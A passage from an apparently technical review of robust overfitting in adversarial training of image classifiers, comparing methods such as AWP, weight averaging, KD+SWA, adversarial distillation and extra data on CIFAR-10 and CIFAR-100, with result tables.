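| Weight averaging | 60.0 | 53.0 | 10.0 | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| Label smoothing | 61.2 | 54.0 | 8.0 | 0.65 | 2.72 |

Flatter networks are often not much more robust here. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat regions, has the best average-case score in the table but only a middling test error. Label smoothing almost halves the average-case score of plain PGD training but lowers the final error by only 1.6 points. A less confident network has a lower loss on the images it misclassifies, and that loss probably changes less when the weights shift. The correlation between flatness and robust loss could therefore partly reflect confidence.

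Robust training error predicts the size of the best-to-last gap at least as well as flatness does. Across the 19 methods that Stutz and colleagues list, the gap correlates at about −0.85 with final training error and 0.77 with the average-case score. The seven methods with a gap below one point all had a final training error of at least 30%. So flatness may simply accompany a looser fit to the training images.

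Wu, Xia and Wang conclude that a flatter loss surface helps only if the network still learns to resist attacks on its training images. Random weight shifts made the surface about as flat as AWP did only when they were as large as the weights themselves, and the network then became less robust because it could no longer fit the training images well. AWP produced its flattest surface at a large γ of 0.02, but robustness fell on both training and test images.

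*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that small weight shifts slightly improved the best checkpoint of a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but large ones made it much worse. The results also depended on which images were used to compute the shifts. Using only small-loss images was enough to stop the overfitting, while using only large-loss images failed to stop it and lowered robustness. If flatness were the whole explanation, the choice of images should matter less.

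Their method shifts the weights using only small-loss images, as does the weight-perturbation version of MLCAT, from the same group. After each shift, it rechecks which images have a loss below the limit, and it stops when none are left or it reaches a set number of steps. On CIFAR-10, its final accuracy under PGD-20 was 58.01%, compared with 54.64% for AWP. On CIFAR-100, the difference was only 0.16 points.

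Part of the CIFAR-10 gain may be specific to the attack. In a WideResNet, the method scored 4.3 points higher than AWP under PGD-20 but only 0.8 points higher under C&W, an attack that directly reduces the correct class's lead over the others. MLCAT's advantage shrank similarly under AutoAttack.

A method can also flatten the loss surface without being designed to. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) softens the training labels and doesn't perturb the weights, yet this produced a flatter loss surface on CIFAR-10 than ordinary adversarial training. Flatness therefore seems to be a useful sign of less overfitting, but the evidence that it is a separate cause is weaker than the evidence for AWP's effect on the fit.

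### Averaging weights and learning from teachers

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights, like FOMO's stable model. With a decay rate of 0.999 and an update after every batch of 128 images, half of the average comes from the last 693 batches, or less than two passes through CIFAR-10. The average therefore overfits once those recent weights do. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that averaging made a WideResNet-28-10 more robust on CIFAR-10, but that the averaged network still increasingly overfitted after the learning rate dropped.

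KD+SWA combines weight averaging with knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher's predictions. It uses two teachers, one trained adversarially and one trained normally, and starts averaging when the learning rate first drops. Tianlong Chen and colleagues viewed distillation as smoothing the network's outputs and averaging as smoothing its weights.

Tianlong Chen and colleagues found averaging and the ordinary teacher essential, but Chengyu Dong and colleagues almost closed the gap with the robust teacher alone, after carefully choosing the temperature and the weight of the original labels. They also showed that KD+SWA doesn't reliably prevent overfitting when the starting epoch or decay rate of the average changes. With better-tuned teacher labels, the gap stayed close to zero under the same changes. Distillation therefore seems to do more than averaging to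 stop robust accuracy from declining, while averaging mainly raises its peak.

### Why a robust teacher can make overfitting worse

A more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace this to training images that the student can't learn to classify robustly. If the teacher is confident about these images, the student can match its predictions only by memorising irrelevant details.

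For each architecture, 60 networks were trained on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. An image was called unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks, each at its best checkpoint, misclassified it under attack. There were 8,979 unlearnable images for MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10.

Lee and Chung conclude that larger networks can learn more of the images, but part of the decrease in images that every network misclassified may come from less agreement between the networks. The number of images that all 60 networks classified correctly also fell, from 21,899 with ResNet-18 to 16,397 with WideResNet-34-10. If networks vary more, fewer images will be misclassified by all of them, even if a typical network hasn't learned more.

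Their theory uses a two-layer student and two kinds of artificial image. Learnable images contain a signal that the student can detect, and unlearnable ones contain a signal that it can't. Let z be the student's output in favour of the correct class and q the probability that the teacher gives to that class. For logistic loss, the slope of the loss with respect to z is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}-q$$

Before the student has learned anything about an unlearnable image, z is close to zero. If the teacher's output is uncertain, with q at 0.5, the slope is zero and the image has almost no effect on training. If q is close to 1, the slope is about −0.5, which pushes the student to raise z. Since the student can't detect the signal, it does so by memorising the noise in that image. An attacker can later use this memorised noise to override the signal in new images.

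Lee and Chung prove that an uncertain teacher gives a robust test error near zero on learnable images, while a confident teacher gives an error of at least about one half. Training on one-hot labels has the same effect as a confident teacher. The student learns the detectable signal before it memorises noise, which is consistent with robustness rising and then falling, although the theorems give the error only at the end of training.

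Two assumptions limit how far this applies to real networks. The student's weights are fixed at zero in the direction of the second signal, so it can't detect that signal. The theorem for harmful noise also assumes that the number of unlearnable images is at most proportional to the logarithm of the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 that logarithm is about 8, but thousands of images are unlearnable for ResNet-18.

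The experiments on real images are more persuasive. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable CIFAR-10 images with unlearnable ones, overfitting worsened with PGD training and with a confident teacher, but not with an uncertain one. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that hard images make overfitting worse.

They then compared two published teachers, using five distillation methods on full CIFAR-10. On unlearnable images, one teacher's predictions had an entropy of 0.059, which means it assigned almost all the probability to one class. The other teacher's predictions had an entropy of 1.882, compared with 2.3 for equal probabilities across all ten classes.

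| Average over five distillation methods | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy, no attack (%) | 84.33 | 85.10 |
| Final accuracy, PGD-20 (%) | 42.46 | 54.97 |
| Final accuracy, AutoAttack (%) | 40.68 | 50.59 |
| Fall from the best checkpoint (points) | 7.23 | 0.53 |

Early stopping would not have removed the difference, because the students' PGD-20 scores peaked at roughly 49.7% and 55.5%, calculated by adding each student's fall back to its final score. Among a larger group of teachers, those with higher entropy on unlearnable images also tended to produce more robust students, while the teachers' own robust accuracy correlated negatively with their students'.

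Entropy may not be the only reason, because the two teachers also differ in architecture and training. A teacher that is uncertain about unlearnable images may be less confident about other images too. Softening the confident teacher's labels only on the unlearnable images would show how much those images matter.

### Weight decay and augmentation

Weight decay and data augmentation are simpler ways to limit how closely a network fits its training images. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, strong weight decay delayed overfitting and lowered the final error from 62.8% to 58.1%. But it didn't improve the early-stopped network, whose error was 54.8%, compared with 54.6% for plain PGD training. With weight clipping, which limits the size of each weight, the final and early-stopped errors were the same, but the network was less robust than one trained with plain PGD and stopped early.

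Augmentation can do better, depending on how it changes the images. AutoAugment, which applies transformations found by an automatic search, ended with 54.0% error and had almost no gap. Cutout and mixup did worse than early stopping in Rice and colleagues' experiments. AutoAugment's final network had only 0.6 points less error than early-stopped PGD training, which could easily be chance, because an error of about 54% measured on 1,000 test images has a standard error of 1.6 points.

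### More images

Extra images have a larger effect. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10 and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. With early stopping, robust error fell to 40.2%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint without extra images. This was the only method they tried that clearly improved on early stopping alone. Over the last five epochs of training, the error averaged 47.1% but fluctuated strongly, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points.

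Robust overfitting can disappear with enough extra data. Stutz and colleagues found no gap between the early-stopped and final networks when they added unlabelled images. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* also reports that overfitting disappeared in a WideResNet-28-10 trained on additional photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. Weight averaging still made that network more robust, so its benefit doesn't depend on overfitting.

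AWP helps less when training already uses extra data. In Wu, Xia and Wang's experiments with WideResNets, AWP raised the best AutoAttack score by 1.4 points for PGD training and 3.1 for TRADES, but by only 0.5 for a method that uses 500,000 additional unlabelled images. This is consistent with AWP and extra data partly solving the same problem.

Extra data may help because the network trains on each image less often. A 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10 shows each training image 200 times, which comes to 10 million images including repeats. With 500,000 additional images, a run of the same length would show each one about 18 times if it drew them evenly. With 100 million images from a generative model, it would rarely show the same one twice, so the network would have little chance to memorise individual images.

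Generated images may be less useful than real photographs, because a generative model trained only on CIFAR-10 learns from the same 50,000 images as the classifier and may reproduce their gaps and ambiguities. The experiments with extra photographs don't test this. Comparing the best and last checkpoints of networks trained on equal numbers of real and generated images would show whether extra images help by adding new content or only because the network sees each image less often.

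However, training on many generated images doesn't make a network a good teacher. The confident teacher in Lee and Chung's comparison is a WideResNet-70-16 whose published name indicates training with 100 million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Students trained on its predictions for the original training set still overfitted by 5 to 8 points on CIFAR-10.

### Comparing the methods

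The broadest comparison is by Ramkumar and colleagues, who tested PreActResNet-18 networks with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. They also proposed FOMO, the method with the best scores. Training times are for CIFAR-10 on a single graphics card, and the time for KD+SWA includes training both teachers. IDBH is an augmentation method that Li and Spratling proposed in 2023. The MLCAT row shows the weight-perturbation version of MLCAT.

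| Training | CIFAR-10, best (%) | Last (%) | Gap (points) | CIFAR-100, best (%) | Last (%) | Gap (points) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.72 | 42.60 | 5.12 | 24.53 | 20.21 | 4.32 | 132.6 |
| TRADES | 48.37 | 46.94 | 1.43 | 24.51 | 22.86 | 1.65 | not given |
| Weight averaging | 49.92 | 43.82 | 6.10 | 25.95 | 21.02 | 4.93 | 133.1 |
| KD+SWA | 49.87 | 49.74 | 0.13 | 26.04 | 25.99 | 0.05 | 290.8 |
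| Temporal ensembling | 50.11 | 49.14 | 0.97 | 26.04 | 25.13 | 0.91 | not given |
| AWP | 50.34 | 49.64 | 0.70 | 25.26 | 25.07 | 0.19 | 143.8 |
| MLCAT | 50.70 | 50.32 | 0.38 | 25.86 | 25.18 | 0.68 | not given |
| IDBH | 50.74 | 49.99 | 0.75 | not given | not given | not given | not given |
| FOMO | 51.37 | 51.28 | 0.09 | 27.57 | 27.49 | 0.08 | 137.1 |

The methods differ much more in their final scores than in their best ones. Weight averaging has the largest gap between its best and final scores on both datasets, yet its best CIFAR-10 checkpoint is slightly more robust than KD+SWA's, which takes more than twice as long to train. That checkpoint also trails those of temporal ensembling, AWP, MLCAT and IDBH by less than a point. If training can be stopped early, weight averaging provides most of the improvement with almost no extra computation.

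Small differences in this table mean little. In Yu and colleagues' MLCAT study, AWP's best score in the same type of network was 49.94%, compared with 50.34% in this table, and some of the methods here differ by no more than that.

The comparison also may not follow a single protocol. Ramkumar and colleagues say they trained the other methods with those methods' original settings, but their MLCAT scores on CIFAR-10 match Yu and colleagues' published results to two decimals, and their PGD-20 scores for AWP on CIFAR-10 and SVHN match Wu, Xia and Wang's. New runs would be very unlikely to give identical numbers, so at least some of the scores probably come from the earlier papers. FOMO's best PGD-20 scores under the ℓ2 budget, 72.69% on CIFAR-10 and 45.60% on CIFAR-100, are also identical to AWP's published ones, so that table may contain an error. On the other hand, Ramkumar and colleagues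 held out a tenth of the training images for validation, which could have disadvantaged FOMO against methods trained on all of them.

The ranking also changes with the network and dataset. For a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, the gap under PGD-20 was 0.09 points with AWP, 0.46 with FOMO and 1.18 with KD+SWA. On SVHN, AWP and KD+SWA still lost about three points after their peaks, while FOMO lost 0.57. A method that almost closes the gap on CIFAR-10 may therefore still need early stopping on another dataset.
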